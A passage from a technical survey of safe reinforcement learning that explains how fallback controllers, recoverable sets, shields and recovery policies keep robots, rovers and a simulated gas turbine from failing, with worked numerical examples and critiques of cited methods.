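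Feng and colleagues then tested samples from the learned set to find a subset in which, with very high confidence, at most 1% of states lead to a violation. For the quadrotor, this subset included nearly the whole learned set. They also used the method on a small real car, which drove ten laps at up to 1.5 m/s without a collision. When the car drove without the method, it collided three times in the first lap.

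A 1% failure rate among random samples is weaker than a proof for every state. The rate may also be higher for a learning agent, which doesn't choose its states at random. If speed earns reward, for example, the agent will spend much of its time near the edge of the set, where the network's mistakes are likely to be.

### Removing states until none drop out

A set of states is control invariant if, from every state in it, at least one allowed action leads to a state that is also in it. It is robust if this holds for every disturbance within stated limits. *Recurrent Control Barrier Functions* (2025) notes that the states left over after a reachability calculation with no time limit form the largest safe control invariant set. The two approaches therefore have the same goal, but the second works directly with sets, as *On the Limits of Robust Control Under Adversarial Disturbances* (2025)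 describes:

1. Start with *C*₀, the set of all harmless states.
2. Remove every state from which no action is sure to lead to a state in *C*₀. The rest is *C*₁.
3. Remove every state from which no action is sure to lead to a state in *C*₁, which leaves *C*₂, and so on.
4. Stop when a round removes nothing.

The set *C*ₖ contains the states that some policy can keep harmless for at least *k* more steps. For the turbine at fuel 0.9, *C*₀ includes humming up to 10.5. The next rounds lower this limit to 5.9, 3.5, 2.2, 1.5, 1.1, 0.89, 0.77 and 0.73, where it stays. Humming of 1.0 first exceeds the limit in the sixth round, which matches the fallback started there failing on its sixth step.

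Sometimes there are no states from which a fallback is safe. If gusts can push a hovering quadrotor sideways harder than its rotors can push back, they can eventually blow it out of any region, however large. The designers then need stronger rotors or a rule against flying in such wind.

Engineers can use the set quickly once they have it. Krasowski and colleagues calculated control invariant sets in advance for a simulated pendulum and quadrotor, so during training the computer only had to check whether every possible next state was in the set.

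The set of states from which a fallback is safe is hard to calculate. On a grid, the work grows with the number of variables as fast as it does for reachability. In a linear system, where the next state is a weighted sum of the present state and the action, engineers can avoid the grid by describing the set with a list of inequalities. But each round of the calculation can add more inequalities, so with many variables the list can become too long to manage. Researchers are still working on the linear case. *The Maximal Robust Positively Invariant Set for Linear Difference Inclusions* (2026) concerns linear systems whose coefficients are uncertain, and *Robust Data-Driven Invariant Sets for Nonlinear Systems* (2025) concerns nonlinear systems for which engineers have data.

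### Simulating the fallback forward

If engineers already have a fallback, they can use simulation to test one state at a time instead of calculating the whole set. Bastani uses this kind of simulation for robots with resting states. The turbine never quite comes to rest, so its simulation has to end in a terminal set that the fallback never leaves, such as every state with fuel 0.40 or 0.45 and humming of at most 6. A state passes if the simulation reaches this set within the time limit *T* without a fatal reward on the way.

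Starting from fuel 0.9 and humming 0.7, the turbine enters this terminal set on the tenth step. With a limit of five steps, the test would reject every state above fuel 0.70, because the fuel can't come down fast enough. With a longer limit, the test can accept more states but takes longer to compute.

*Robust Adaptive Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2026) calls the result an implicit safe set because it is defined by a test rather than a list of its members. Computation time depends mostly on the length of the simulation and the complexity of the model, so extra variables add much less work than they do on a grid. In Kim and colleagues' highway simulation, a car with eight state variables has a fallback that changes lanes within 3 seconds. Their simplest method took an average of 2.6 milliseconds per decision. That checks one state, while the 17-day grid calculation would cover all of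 them, but the agent only needs to know about the states it is about to enter.

The test still rejects states that only a different fallback could handle. *SafeSpace* (2026) addresses this by combining the safe sets of fallback controllers. *Backup Control Barrier Functions with Memory for Online Set Expansion* (2026) enlarges the set while the system is running. This is possible because every state along a successful simulation is recoverable, so a later simulation can stop when it reaches one of them.

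A simulation can also miss a collision that happens between the times it checks. *SafeSpace* points out that this makes the set of safe states larger than it should be. A car travelling at 20 m/s moves a metre between samples 0.05 seconds apart, so a simulated car could pass through a lamp post. Thickening every obstacle by half a metre would prevent this at that speed.

If disturbances can change the outcome, a single simulation isn't enough to show that a fallback is safe from a given state. The computer has to track a region containing every state the system might be in at each step, and check that all of those states are harmless. The region tends to grow with each step, so long fallbacks are harder to verify than short ones.

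### Errors in the model and the sensors

All three methods calculate the recoverable set for a model of the machine, and the real machine may behave differently. Brunke and colleagues list the usual reasons: an imperfect model of the robot's motion, noisy sensors, and an incomplete description of the surroundings.

Small errors in the equation can matter a great deal. Suppose the real turbine's humming grows by 5% more per step than the equation predicts. The state with fuel 0.9 and humming 0.7 passed the test, but the fallback starting there now gets a reward of about −1.28 on its sixth step. The error compounds because each step multiplies the humming that the previous step left.

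The remedy is to calculate with the worst case. Krasowski and colleagues accept a model that also includes behaviour the real system never shows. For the rover at 2 m/s, the engineers might allow for brakes that are 10% weaker than expected, a speed reading that is 0.1 m/s too low, and a distance reading that is 10 centimetres too long. The braking distance is then 2.1²/(2 × 0.9) = 2.45 metres. Adding the distance error, the rover needs a reading of 2.55 metres instead of 2.

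For longer manoeuvres, Brunke and colleagues describe a common technique that plans with a simple model but tightens the limits. A second controller keeps the real system within a known distance of the plan. If the robot can stray by up to 20 centimetres, the plan stays an extra 20 centimetres from every obstacle.

The calculation must allow for sensor error separately, because the agent may be outside the recoverable set when its sensor readings indicate that it is inside. Paudel and Borquez (2026), in *Estimation-Aware Reachability*, simulated a quadrotor that flies towards an obstacle and knows its position only approximately. They used reachability analysis to calculate the unsafe states and had a filter take over when the estimated position came close to them. With this ordinary filter, the quadrotor still collided in 70.8% of runs because the filter took over too late.

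Their alternative makes uncertainty part of the state. It counts a position as a failure if it is within κ standard deviations of the obstacle, measured in the direction in which the estimate is least certain, and it treats surprising sensor readings as moves by the opponent. The quadrotor collided in 1.55% of runs with κ = 2 and in none of 2,000 with κ = 3. The proof guarantees less than these results suggest. It shows that the quadrotor is clear of the obstacle at any given moment with a probability of at least 1 − *e*^(−κ²/2), which is 98.9% for κ = 3, but not that it stays clear for a whole flight with that probability.

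A fixed margin worked nearly as well. With a typical margin and κ = 3, the ordinary filter collided in 0.2% of runs. With the largest margin it had no collisions, but it turned away from the obstacle earlier than Paudel and Borquez's filter did. Their approach also increases the number of variables from six to nine, which is too many for a grid, so they had to use a neural network. For a machine whose sensor error hardly changes, the fixed margin may be the better choice.

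### When caution leaves no room

An over-cautious model rejects states from which the fallback would have worked. This doesn't make the fallback unsafe, but the agent never learns what it could have done in those states. In a second simulation, Paudel and Borquez had one vehicle avoid another under deliberately heavy sensor noise. Allowing for the noise made the unsafe area 14 to 37 times as large on average, depending on how uncertain the estimate was. The collision rate fell from 24–30% with the ordinary filter to 2.5% or less with the new one, but the new filter stepped in during at least 91% of runs.

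In the turbine example, the set of states from which the fallback is safe can quickly disappear. Suppose the engineers aren't sure how fast humming grows, so they assume it grows by a fixed percentage more per step than the equation gives. The highest humming from which the fallback passes at fuel 0.9, again calculated directly, is as follows.

| Assumed extra growth per step | Highest humming at fuel 0.9 |
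|---|---|
| None | 0.73 |
| 5% | 0.50 |
| 10% | 0.33 |
| 15% | 0.22 |

An agent that climbs quietly from low fuel loses less than the table suggests. It can reach fuel 0.85 with the exact model and 0.80 with any of the three margins.

With a margin above about 18%, no state passes at any fuel level. The fallback always ends by alternating between fuel 0.40 and 0.45, where the model predicts that this much extra growth will make the humming slowly increase instead of dying down. With a margin of 20%, the humming becomes fatal after about 240 steps even from the quietest start. If the real turbine follows the original equations, the humming would not build up like this, but the agent would still be permitted only the fallback's action.

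Two papers try to reduce such margins for the forward-simulation method. *Uncertainty Estimators for Robust Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2025) estimates the uncertainty, and *Robust Adaptive Backup Control Barrier Functions* adapts to it. For the turbine, switching to a fallback that alternates between fuel 0.35 and 0.40 would also help. The humming would then die down even with 20% extra growth, so the agent could explore at low fuel again. The agent still couldn't go to fuel 0.9 without better measurements of how fast the humming grows.

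## What to do when no safe fallback is given in advance

The gas turbine had a cautious controller to fall back on, but a robot arm learning to plug in a USB connector may have nothing similar. If the arm freezes, it may leave the connector jammed against the socket, with no existing program to back it out. Engineers can have the arm learn a fallback before it explores, or let it go only where it has a known way back. Thananjeyan's doctoral thesis on robot learning, *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Learned Safe Sets* (2022), develops algorithms of both kinds.

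### Learning to avoid the worst moment

Ordinary reinforcement learning maximises total reward, so it may learn a fallback that passes through a disaster. Hans and colleagues instead train the fallback to make the lowest reward still to come as high as possible. They do this by altering the Bellman equation, which defines the value of an action in terms of the values of the actions available afterwards. Their version is

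*Q*(*s*, *a*) = min over *s*′ of min(*R*(*s*, *a*, *s*′), max over *a*′ of *Q*(*s*′, *a*′)).

*Q*(*s*, *a*) is the worst reward the agent will get if it takes action *a* in state *s* and then acts as cautiously as it can. The inner minimum gives the lower of this step's reward and the worst later reward. The outer minimum gives the value for the worst next state the action can lead to. The fallback takes the action with the highest *Q*.

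Suppose a simpler turbine has three states: high power, humming and idling. At high power, it can hold or cut its power. Holding earns a reward of 3 but makes the turbine hum. Clearing the hum earns −2 and returns the turbine to high power. Cutting power earns 0.2 and leaves the turbine idling, which earns 0.2 per step from then on. As before, a reward below −1 is fatal.

Starting with every *Q* at 3, the highest reward, and applying the equation repeatedly solves it. The last column gives the ordinary total, with rewards discounted by a factor of 0.9 per step.

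| State and action | Reward now | *Q* after round 1 | *Q* after round 2 | Ordinary total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High power, hold | 3 | 3 | −2 | 6.3 |
| High power, cut | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 2.0 |
| Humming, clear | −2 | −2 | −2 | 3.7 |
| Idling, stay | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 2.0 |

After one round of updates, holding still looks best. In the second round, the −2 from the humming state lowers the value of holding still, and the values then stop changing. The fallback therefore cuts the power, while an ordinary learner would hold still and make a fatal transition every second step.

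If every *Q* value starts at −10, it stays there, because taking a minimum can't raise it. All actions then look equally bad, even though the equation is satisfied. Hans and colleagues therefore specify a "non-trivial" solution.

The equation also doesn't account for how likely an outcome is. If every action has a one in a million chance of a reward of −5, they all score −5 or less, and the fallback may have no basis for choosing between them. Nor does the equation favor actions that return the agent to familiar states, which Hans and colleagues want a fallback to do. If the worst reward is the same, an action that leads back to idling scores no better than one that leaves the turbine circling through other states.

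### Estimating risk from recorded failures

Rewards often don't indicate danger, and an arm that sees its surroundings through cameras has far too many states to list. *Recovery RL* (2020), which appeared in a journal in 2021, learns from examples of violations instead:

1. Collect recordings that include violations of the safety rule.
2. Use them to estimate the risk that an action will lead to a violation.
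3. Train a task policy that pursues only the reward, and a separate recovery policy that leads the agent to safety.
4. Let the recovery policy act whenever a violation is likely.

Write *c* = 1 if a step violates the rule and *c* = 0 if it doesn't. The risk estimate then satisfies

risk(*s*, *a*) = *c* + (1 − *c*) × γ × (expected risk of the next state and action).

The discount γ makes distant violations count for less. With γ = 0.99, a violation certain to happen in 10 steps gives a risk of 0.90, and one certain to happen in 100 steps gives 0.37.

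The researchers tested the method on six simulated tasks and on a real robot that avoided obstacles using camera images. Its ratio of successes to violations was 2 to 20 times higher than that of five earlier methods in simulation, and 3 times higher on the robot. A high ratio doesn't mean that violations are rare, because an agent that succeeds often can still commit many of them.

### When the risk estimate is itself a guess

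A risk estimate trained on recordings may be wrong in situations the recordings don't cover. It may be low there only because the recordings contain no failures in those situations. *SEVI* (2026) adds a measure of how well the data support the estimate, and switches to the recovery policy if either the risk or the uncertainty is too high.

A single neural network produces both. For each state and action, it outputs four numbers, *m*, ν, α and β. The risk is *m* squeezed into the range from 0 to 1, and the uncertainty is

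β / (ν(α − 1)),

where ν represents the strength of the evidence behind *m*. Suppose *m* = −1, α = 2 and β = 1. The risk is then 0.27. If ν is 10, the uncertainty is 0.1, and if ν is 1, it is 1. In the USB task, the limits are 0.65 for risk and 0.45 for uncertainty, so the arm may take the action in the first case but not in the second, although the predicted risk is the same. During training, the network pays a penalty for claiming strong evidence when its estimate turns out to be wrong.

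The recovery policy trains on 200 recordings of human operators for the USB task and 150 for each of two simulated tasks. Its training rewards low predicted risk and keeps its actions close to the operators', because it has little data on other actions.

In the USB task, a real robot arm had to pick up a connector and insert it without pressing too hard or entering forbidden areas above a computer's motherboard. Each method trained in three separate three-hour sessions.

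| Method | Success after training | Unsafe events per session |
|---|---|---|
| No fallback | 71% | 56 |
| Recovery policy with a standard risk estimate | 68% | 35 |
| Recovery policy with the new network's risk estimate only | 66% | 32 |
| Recovery policy with risk and uncertainty | 83% | 15 |

All three versions with a fallback use the same recovery policy, so most of the improvement over the standard estimate comes from the uncertainty measure. The shared policy also means that the second row doesn't test *Recovery RL* as published. The advantage was smaller in a simulated task in which the robot had to put a nut on a peg, with 310 unsafe events under the full method and 358 under the standard estimate.

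Fifteen unsafe events in three hours is an average of one every 12 minutes. The safety check and the recovery policy both come from limited data, so either can fail at any stage of training, and *SEVI* offers no formal guarantee. When the researchers moved cables and added unfamiliar objects, the full method detected 57% of unsafe attempts, down from 82% in familiar conditions.

Discounting also lowers the estimated risk of later violations. The arm takes ten actions a second, and with γ = 0.99 a certain violation 43 steps away gives a risk of 0.649, just under the limit. Even with a perfect estimate, the method would therefore allow an action that is certain to lead to a violation 4.3 seconds later. The risk rises as the violation gets closer, so the recovery policy can usually still take over, but it can't prevent the violation if the arm has entered a trap state by then.

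### Learning both policies together

Some safety rules depend on what happened earlier. Suppose the turbine may hum above 4 for at most three steps in a row. The agent can't tell from the current fuel and humming whether this is the first loud step or the fourth, so it also needs a counter of consecutive loud steps.

*RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) states such rules in temporal logic, a formal language for what must happen always, eventually or within a number of steps. A program converts each rule into an automaton, a small machine that tracks how close the agent is to breaking the rule. For the turbine, the automaton is just the counter. The agent then treats fuel, humming and the count as its state, and a violation becomes a state to avoid, like any other.

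The task policy and the fallback learn from the same experience. The fallback minimises the probability that the agent ever breaks the rule, and a violation counts the same however far in the future it happens. The agent may take the task policy's action if the probability of a violation, assuming it follows the fallback permanently afterwards, is below that step's share of a safety budget. With a budget of 1% over 100 steps, each step's share might be 0.01%.

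Goodall and Belardinelli criticise *Recovery RL* for estimating the risk of the task policy and the fallback acting together. If the task policy is still poorly trained, an action can be rated as dangerous even though the fallback could handle the consequences, so the fallback takes over too often. Estimating the risk for the fallback alone makes the check match the recoverable set more closely.

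According to their first theorem, the agent breaks the rule with probability at most ε if the shares add up to no more than ε and the fallback's own risk from the start is below ε. This guarantee seems too strong. Suppose ε is 1%, and every action in the starting state has a 0.9% risk. The fallback takes the first step, and the task policy may still add nearly 1% afterwards, for a total of about 1.9%. Counting the fallback's initial risk towards ε would fix this.

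#### When the guarantee begins

The method has three modes, which differ in how the agent calculates the risk.

| Mode | Source of the risk figures | When the guarantee begins |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | Known probabilities of every transition | At the first step |
| Model-based | Probabilities estimated by counting outcomes | Once the agent has tried every action in every state often enough |
| Model-free | Risk learned directly by trial and error | In the limit of endless training |

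In the exact mode, engineers can calculate the fallback before training, so the agent doesn't have to learn it by having accidents. In the other modes, the agent can break the rule early on because its risk estimates are still wrong. The proof for the model-free mode shows that the safety check eventually stops making mistakes, but not how long that takes.

"Often enough" can be a very large number. The theorem for the model-based mode requires the number of tries for each action in each state to be of the order of

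(*H*/ε′)² × *S* × ln(*SA*/δ),

where *H* is how many steps ahead the check looks, ε′ is the error allowed in the risk, *S* and *A* are the numbers of states and actions, and δ is the chance that the estimates are wrong. One of the test tasks has only 20 states and 2 actions. The agent has to keep a buffer of data from running empty. With the experiment's settings of *H* = 5, ε′ = 0.0005 and δ = 0.0001, the formula gives about 26 billion tries of each action in each state, ignoring constants. The experiments therefore tell more about how the method performs in practice than this theorem does.

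#### What the experiments show

The table gives the share of episodes in which the agent kept to the rule.

| Task | Target | Exact | Model-based | Model-free |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data buffer | 96% | 95.1% | 98.5% | 96.1% |
| Crossing a bridge over lava | 95% | 100% | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| Small Pacman game | 99% | 99.7% | 98.4% | 89.4% |

The averages for the data buffer and the model-based Pacman agent are close enough to their targets that chance or small errors could explain the gaps. The model-free Pacman agent clearly missed its target. The game has 8,124 states, so the agent had much more to learn than in the buffer task. The model-based agent was safer, but it scored only 0.06 out of a possible 1, compared with 0.91 for the model-free agent. It avoided the ghost but mostly didn't collect the food.

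These figures cover only the last 100 episodes of training, so they don't show how often the agents broke the rules earlier on. That frequency would be the most important number for a real turbine, though it doesn't matter for a simulated Pacman.

Goodall and Belardinelli also tested a neural-network version on the video game Seaquest, in which a submarine rescues divers. One rule required the submarine to surface within 30 steps of picking up a diver. The violation rate was 86% lower than for the same kind of agent without a safety mechanism, and the average score was slightly higher. In this version, the agent checks actions in its own learned model of the game, so the reliability of the check depends on how accurate the model is.

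### Keeping a way back

An agent may not need to learn how to escape danger if it never goes anywhere it can't return from. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012) observe in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* that most exploration methods assume every state can be reached from every other, which is false for a physical machine that can break. They therefore restrict the agent to policies that leave it able to return to where it started with at least a chosen probability, given what it believes about what its actions do. Finding the best such policy is computationally intractable in general, so their algorithm searches a smaller set of policies that are guaranteed to be safe under those beliefs.

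*Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2016) combines this with learning which states are harmful. The agent may visit a new state only if it is confident that the state is harmless, that it can get there safely, and that it can get back safely to the states it already trusts. The last condition is called returnability.

A rover on six squares of ground shows what returnability adds. The numbers are heights. The rover can drive down two levels at once but climb only one, and it sees the heights of the squares next to it. It starts at the top left.

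| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| **Bottom** | 3 | 2 | 1 |

The rover first moves to the top middle square. It can now see the top right square, two levels down. Driving there wouldn't damage the rover, but it couldn't climb straight back, and it hasn't yet seen the bottom right square, the only other way out. The returnability requirement therefore rules out the move, which a rule against damage alone would allow.

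The rover instead drives down to the bottom middle square, from which it can climb back. There it sees that the bottom right square has height 1. It may now enter the top right square, because it could leave by going along the bottom and climbing one level at a time.

If the bottom right square had height 0, the two squares on the right would form a pit. The rover could drive into it from either side, but would have to climb two levels to get out either way. It would see this from the bottom middle square and never enter the pit. The way back is a fallback policy that the agent builds as it explores.

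The rover in the example must start somewhere safe, know in advance which climbs it can manage, and measure heights without error. Turchetta and colleagues allow noisy measurements but assume that the agent knows where each action leads. They also make the familiar assumption that similar states are similarly safe, which a crevasse hidden under sand would violate. Moldovan and Abbeel let the agent be unsure where its actions lead, but their guarantee depends on its beliefs being reasonable.

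Thananjeyan describes a version for robots that repeat a task. The robot starts with a set of states from which it has already completed the task. It may explore outside the set as long as it can probably return to it, and it adds new states as it succeeds from them. The theoretical guarantees again require known dynamics, which may include random disturbances.

Returnability can also rule out harmless actions. It would forbid a rover from entering a pit it couldn't leave, even if the rover could rest there indefinitely and the pit were an acceptable place to end a one-way mission. Machines that use up fuel can never return to exactly the same state, because they have less fuel than before. For a quadrotor, the designer would have to define "returning" as reaching a charging station rather than restoring every part of the state.

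### Does learning to be safe require being unsafe?

Learning a fallback seems circular. The agent needs a fallback to learn without accidents, but to learn which states the fallback can handle, the agent seems to need examples of states the fallback can't handle. The theorem for the model-based mode, for example, requires the agent to try every action in every state many times, including actions that break the rule. Researchers have three main approaches to this problem, and each gets the unsafe experience from a source other than the agent's own exploration.

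An agent can learn a fallback in simulation, where the turbine can fail a million times without damaging a real one. The conservative policy in SOOPER may also come from a simulator. But a fallback that works for the simulated machine may not work for the real one. In the earlier calculation, humming that grew 5% faster than expected made a safe state fatal. Running many simulations with different growth rates helps if the real rate is among them, but it doesn't help with a fault that nobody thought to simulate.

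An agent can learn a fallback from human demonstrations instead of from its own mistakes. Hans and colleagues learned one of their turbine fallbacks from a teacher's record, and the USB arm learned its recoveries from human operators. A successful demonstration shows that recovery is possible from a given state, but not how much worse the state could be before recovery becomes impossible. A fallback trained on few demonstrations may therefore be too cautious near the edge of the states they cover, or fail just beyond it. The operators also have to bring the robot close to failure on purpose, which is acceptable with a USB connector but not with an aircraft carrying passengers.

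Offline data come from accidents that have already happened, so this approach works best on machines whose failures are common and do little damage, which are the machines that least need a fallback. *SEVI* recorded 200 failures at a single spot on the motherboard, a gap between two ports where the connector got stuck. Uncertainty about that spot fell steadily across networks trained on 20, 100 and all 200 failures. Nobody could collect that many failures of a power station turbine in one operating condition.

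Engineers can collect examples of violations with less damage by setting the limit below the point where damage occurs. If a socket breaks at a force of 50 newtons, a limit of 20 lets a robot arm exceed the limit many times without breaking the socket. The data then show how to stay below 20 newtons, but the engineers need other evidence that 20 is low enough.

An agent that relies on returnability can learn which states are safe without needing accidents as examples, because it assumes that what it has learned in safe states also applies to similar ones. If that assumption is wrong, the error shows up when the agent gets stuck or breaks something.

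The circularity is less serious if engineers can check the fallback after training it. With a good model of the turbine, they could simulate a learned fallback as in the previous section and let the agent rely on it only where it succeeds. The fallback could then be learned from poor data without making the agent unsafe, although the recoverable set might be small. A connector scraping against a socket is much harder to model accurately, so engineers have to test the USB arm's fallback mostly on the arm itself.

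## Deciding when the fallback takes over and when it gives control back

A fallback that works from a known set of states only helps if the agent starts it while it is still in that set. Before every action, the agent therefore has to decide whether the task policy may act for one more step. The rover that braked in front of the wall already followed the standard rule, which *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* gives as a formula. Write *a* for the action the task policy proposes in state *s*, *F*(*s*, *a*) for all the states it could lead to, *R* for the recoverable set, and π_f for the fallback policy. The agent then executes

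- *a*, if every state in *F*(*s*, *a*) is in *R*
- π_f(*s*), otherwise.

The rule tests the next state, not just the present one, because the fallback might no longer work once the agent has left the recoverable set.

### Simulating the fallback one step ahead

A program can carry out this test by checking whether the next state is in a set that engineers have already calculated. In Bastani's method, model predictive shielding, the program instead predicts the single state that the proposed action leads to and, from that state, runs the forward simulation described earlier. It accepts the action only if the simulated fallback brings the machine safely to rest.

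Bastani's fallback uses a recovery policy to drive the robot towards the nearest resting state and a second policy to hold it there. The recovery policy can itself be trained by reinforcement learning, for example with a penalty equal to the squared distance from the nearest resting state. If it is poorly trained, the simulated robot fails to come to rest and the program rejects the proposed action.

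As an example of the check, suppose a simulation starts the gas turbine at fuel 0.9 and humming 0.18, the minimum at that fuel level, and the task policy proposes keeping the fuel constant. Each "keep" multiplies the humming by 2 × 0.9 = 1.8. These and the other turbine figures below are calculated directly from the equations and don't appear in any paper.

| Proposal | Humming afterwards | Simulated fallback from there | Decision |
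|---|---|---|---|
| First "keep" | 0.32 | Humming peaks at 3.2, then fades | Accept |
| Second "keep" | 0.58 | Humming peaks at 5.7, then fades | Accept |
| Third "keep" | 1.05 | Fatal reward on the sixth step | Refuse |

Looking up the limit gives the same answers, because at fuel 0.9 the fallback works only if the humming is at most about 0.73. After refusing the third "keep", the program lowers the fuel to 0.85. The humming rises to 0.99, which is below the limit of 1.24 at that fuel level.

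### Replacing, correcting or masking the action

Executing the fallback's action is only one way to prevent an unsafe one. Krasowski and colleagues distinguish it from action projection, which corrects the agent's proposal to the nearest safe action, and action masking, which removes unsafe actions from the agent's options before it chooses.

Suppose that after the first "keep", with humming at 0.32, the task policy proposes raising the fuel to 0.95. The humming would rise to 0.62, above the limit of 0.41 at that fuel level. A program that replaces the proposed action with the fallback's action lowers the fuel. A program that corrects the proposed action keeps the fuel constant, which is safe and closer to what the task policy proposed. With masking, the agent can only keep or lower the fuel. If the task policy would have raised the fuel with probability 0.5, kept it with 0.3 and lowered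 it with 0.2, masking scales the last two probabilities up to 0.6 and 0.4.

Replacement needs the least computation because it requires only one safe action. That action can come from a fallback controller or be picked at random from the safe actions, but finding those actions takes time, so the fallback may be the only practical source in fast and complex situations. Masking requires testing every available action, or at least enough to leave the agent a useful choice. Correction requires a measure of distance between actions, which is easy to define for a steering angle but may not exist for a list of unrelated commands.

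Krasowski and colleagues tested the three approaches on a simulated pendulum and quadrotor. All three were safe, and replacement performed best on average across five learning algorithms. However, the goal in both tasks is to hold a machine steady, so a fallback that steadies the machine interferes little with the task. The result may not hold for tasks where the safest action leads away from the goal.

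When the program refuses an action, Banerjee and colleagues' method uses a planner to look for a safe alternative that also makes progress on the task.

### Searching for a plan and storing it

A fixed fallback may miss an escape that another sequence of actions would find. The method in *A predictive safety filter for learning-based control of constrained nonlinear dynamical systems* (2018) searches for such a sequence at every step. It looks for actions *a*₀, *a*₁, …, *a*_(*L*−1) that

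- make the distance between *a*₀ and the task policy's proposal as small as possible
- keep every predicted state harmless
- end after *L* steps in a terminal set, where a known controller can keep the machine indefinitely.

The machine executes *a*₀ and the search starts again. If a safe plan can start with the action the task policy proposes, the filter uses that action as *a*₀.

Suppose the rover is moving at 2 m/s, 2.1 metres from the wall, and its task policy outputs an action that would keep it going. The fallback brakes at the full 1 m/s² and stops the rover 10 centimetres short of the wall. The filter can brake at just under 0.5 m/s² for a tenth of a second, because full braking after that is still enough to prevent a collision. This is closer to the task policy's action, but it uses up the spare distance, and the rover stops almost touching the wall. Correcting actions as little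 as possible tends to leave a machine at the edge of the recoverable set, where errors in the model or the brakes matter more.

The search can also fail, for instance when a disturbance has moved the machine or the computer runs out of time. The filter therefore stores its last successful plan. If that plan had 20 actions and the machine has executed one, the remaining 19 still lead to the terminal set. The machine executes them in order until the search succeeds again or it reaches the terminal set. *Robust Model Predictive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Dynamics* (2019) also stores its recovery plan. It follows that plan as long as the check shows that it works, and otherwise computes a new one.

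Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021), in *Predictive control barrier functions*, point out that even minor deviations from the model used to produce a stored plan can make a filter that relies on that plan fail. They propose a second search that permits violations of the limits but penalises them. This search always has a solution, and over time it brings the machine back to states where the original search works. The machine may break a limit on the way, so the method allows recovery after the guarantee fails but doesn't guarantee safety during the recovery.

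### Giving control back

Under the basic rule, the task policy regains control as soon as it proposes an action that passes. This rule is safe but can work badly. Suppose the turbine's task policy proposes "keep" at every step. After the refusal at fuel 0.9, five more proposals fail and the fallback lowers the fuel to 0.60. One "keep" then passes, and the humming grows to 6.2. The next two proposals fail, and the fallback lowers the fuel to 0.50.

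At fuel 0.50 the humming stays at 6.9. Every further "keep" passes the check, so the fallback never takes over, and the turbine hums loudly forever with a reward of −0.83 per step. Nothing fatal happens, but the fallback could quieten the turbine within a few dozen steps. A well-trained task policy would lower the fuel itself, but one that is still learning might not.

The original Simplex architecture avoided the problem by never giving control back automatically. Once the system had rejected the complex controller, it stayed off until somebody re-enabled it by hand. Phan and colleagues add what they call reverse switching, with a condition for returning control that is stricter than the condition for keeping it. They propose two versions:

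- Simulate the task policy for *T* steps from the present state, and return control if the check would accept all of its actions.
- Return control once the machine is far enough from any state in which the check would refuse the task policy's action.

Their simulated rover uses the second version. At its top speed of 0.8 m/s, the fallback takes over if the rover would otherwise have less than 41 centimetres of free space. It gives control back only at 81 centimetres or more, which guarantees that the check won't reject an action in the next four steps. Between the two thresholds, the current policy stays in control.

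The fallback brakes to a halt, turns to a randomly chosen safe heading and drives away until it has 81 centimetres of clearance, which a rover that only stopped in front of an obstacle would never reach. It took over in 456 of 10,000 simulated runs and was in control for 70,974 steps in total, an average of about 16 seconds per affected run.

The two versions can give different results. If the turbine's fallback keeps control until ten simulated "keeps" in a row would pass, it returns control when fuel is 0.50 and humming is 5.7. This prevents the switching back and forth, but the turbine still gets stuck, this time earning −0.26 per step. A simulation that only counts refusals can't detect that the machine is safe but performing badly. If the fallback instead keeps control until humming is below 1, it returns control after 19 steps, when fuel is 0.45. The humming then continues to fade under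 "keep", and the reward rises to 0.81.

Designers could also require the fallback to stay in control for a fixed time. In the turbine example, 19 steps would be enough, but a louder start would require more.

Phan and colleagues note that the condition for returning control doesn't affect safety, because the ordinary check still applies afterwards. The exact thresholds also made little difference in their experiments. The safety argument holds only if the fallback is safe for as long as it stays in control. In their simulated artificial pancreas, the fallback delivers no insulin, and only low blood sugar counts as harm. A real patient can't go without insulin for long, so the return condition would have to be part of the safety case.

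### Too early or too late

Taking over at the last safe moment interferes least with the task policy, but it leaves no room for errors in the model. The table compares refusing actions at the exact limit for fuel 0.9 with refusing them at half that limit, assuming the fallback keeps control once it has taken over.

| | Refuse above humming 0.73 | Refuse above humming 0.37 |
|---|---|---|
| "Keeps" accepted from humming 0.18 | 2 | 1 |
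| Lowest reward afterwards, if the equations are exact | −0.26 | 0.44 |
| Lowest reward afterwards, if humming grows 5% faster per step | Fatal on the seventh step | −0.02 |

The earlier takeover gives up one step with a reward of 3.2 and prevents a fatal failure if the model is slightly wrong. However, using such a wide margin at every fuel level would limit exploration, as an over-cautious model does. The loss from an unnecessary takeover depends on the fallback. A quadrotor that hovers for two seconds loses little, while a car that pulls off a motorway loses several minutes and faces the risks of the manoeuvre.

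Intervening late can cause problems even with a perfect model. *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* warns that a robot may oscillate or get stuck at the edge of the safe states. The paper's shield intervenes when the task policy would propose an unsafe action at any of the next *N* steps. The program then simulates how the agent and the shield would interact, updates a temporary copy of the agent's action values, and picks the action that looks best given the shield's corrections. A larger *N* gives the robot more time to find a good way round but takes more computation. In the paper's grid-world experiments, even a short look ahead could be enough to find the best path. The method assumes that the surroundings don't change in the meantime.

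### Choosing among several fallbacks

A machine with several fallbacks can choose the one that suits the situation. *Policy Library CBF* distinguishes two kinds of policy. A "backup policy" provably brings the system to a terminal set and keeps it there. A "fallback policy", in the paper's narrower sense, only has to avoid harm in a simulation of length *T*, and what happens after that is unknown.

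The difference matters when the simulation is short. Suppose a rover is 7 metres from a wall and the simulation lasts 3 seconds. Driving straight on at 2 m/s passes the test, because the rover covers only 6 metres. Half a second later, the same policy will fail, and the rover will need another one that passes. Only the first kind of policy is known to be safe at all later times.

The method simulates every policy in the library, including the task policy, and discards those that lead to harm. For each remaining policy, it takes the smallest margin *H* along the simulated path, such as the closest distance to an obstacle. It then finds the actions that keep *H* from shrinking faster than a chosen rate that depends on *H*. For example, if *H* is half a metre and the rate is 2*H* per second, an action may reduce the margin by at most 1 metre per second.

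The method selects the fallback policy that leaves the largest range of permitted actions, then executes the action in that range closest to the task policy's proposal. The fallback therefore limits the action without necessarily taking over. If no fallback policy passes, the machine directly follows the one with the largest margin, which is not guaranteed to work.

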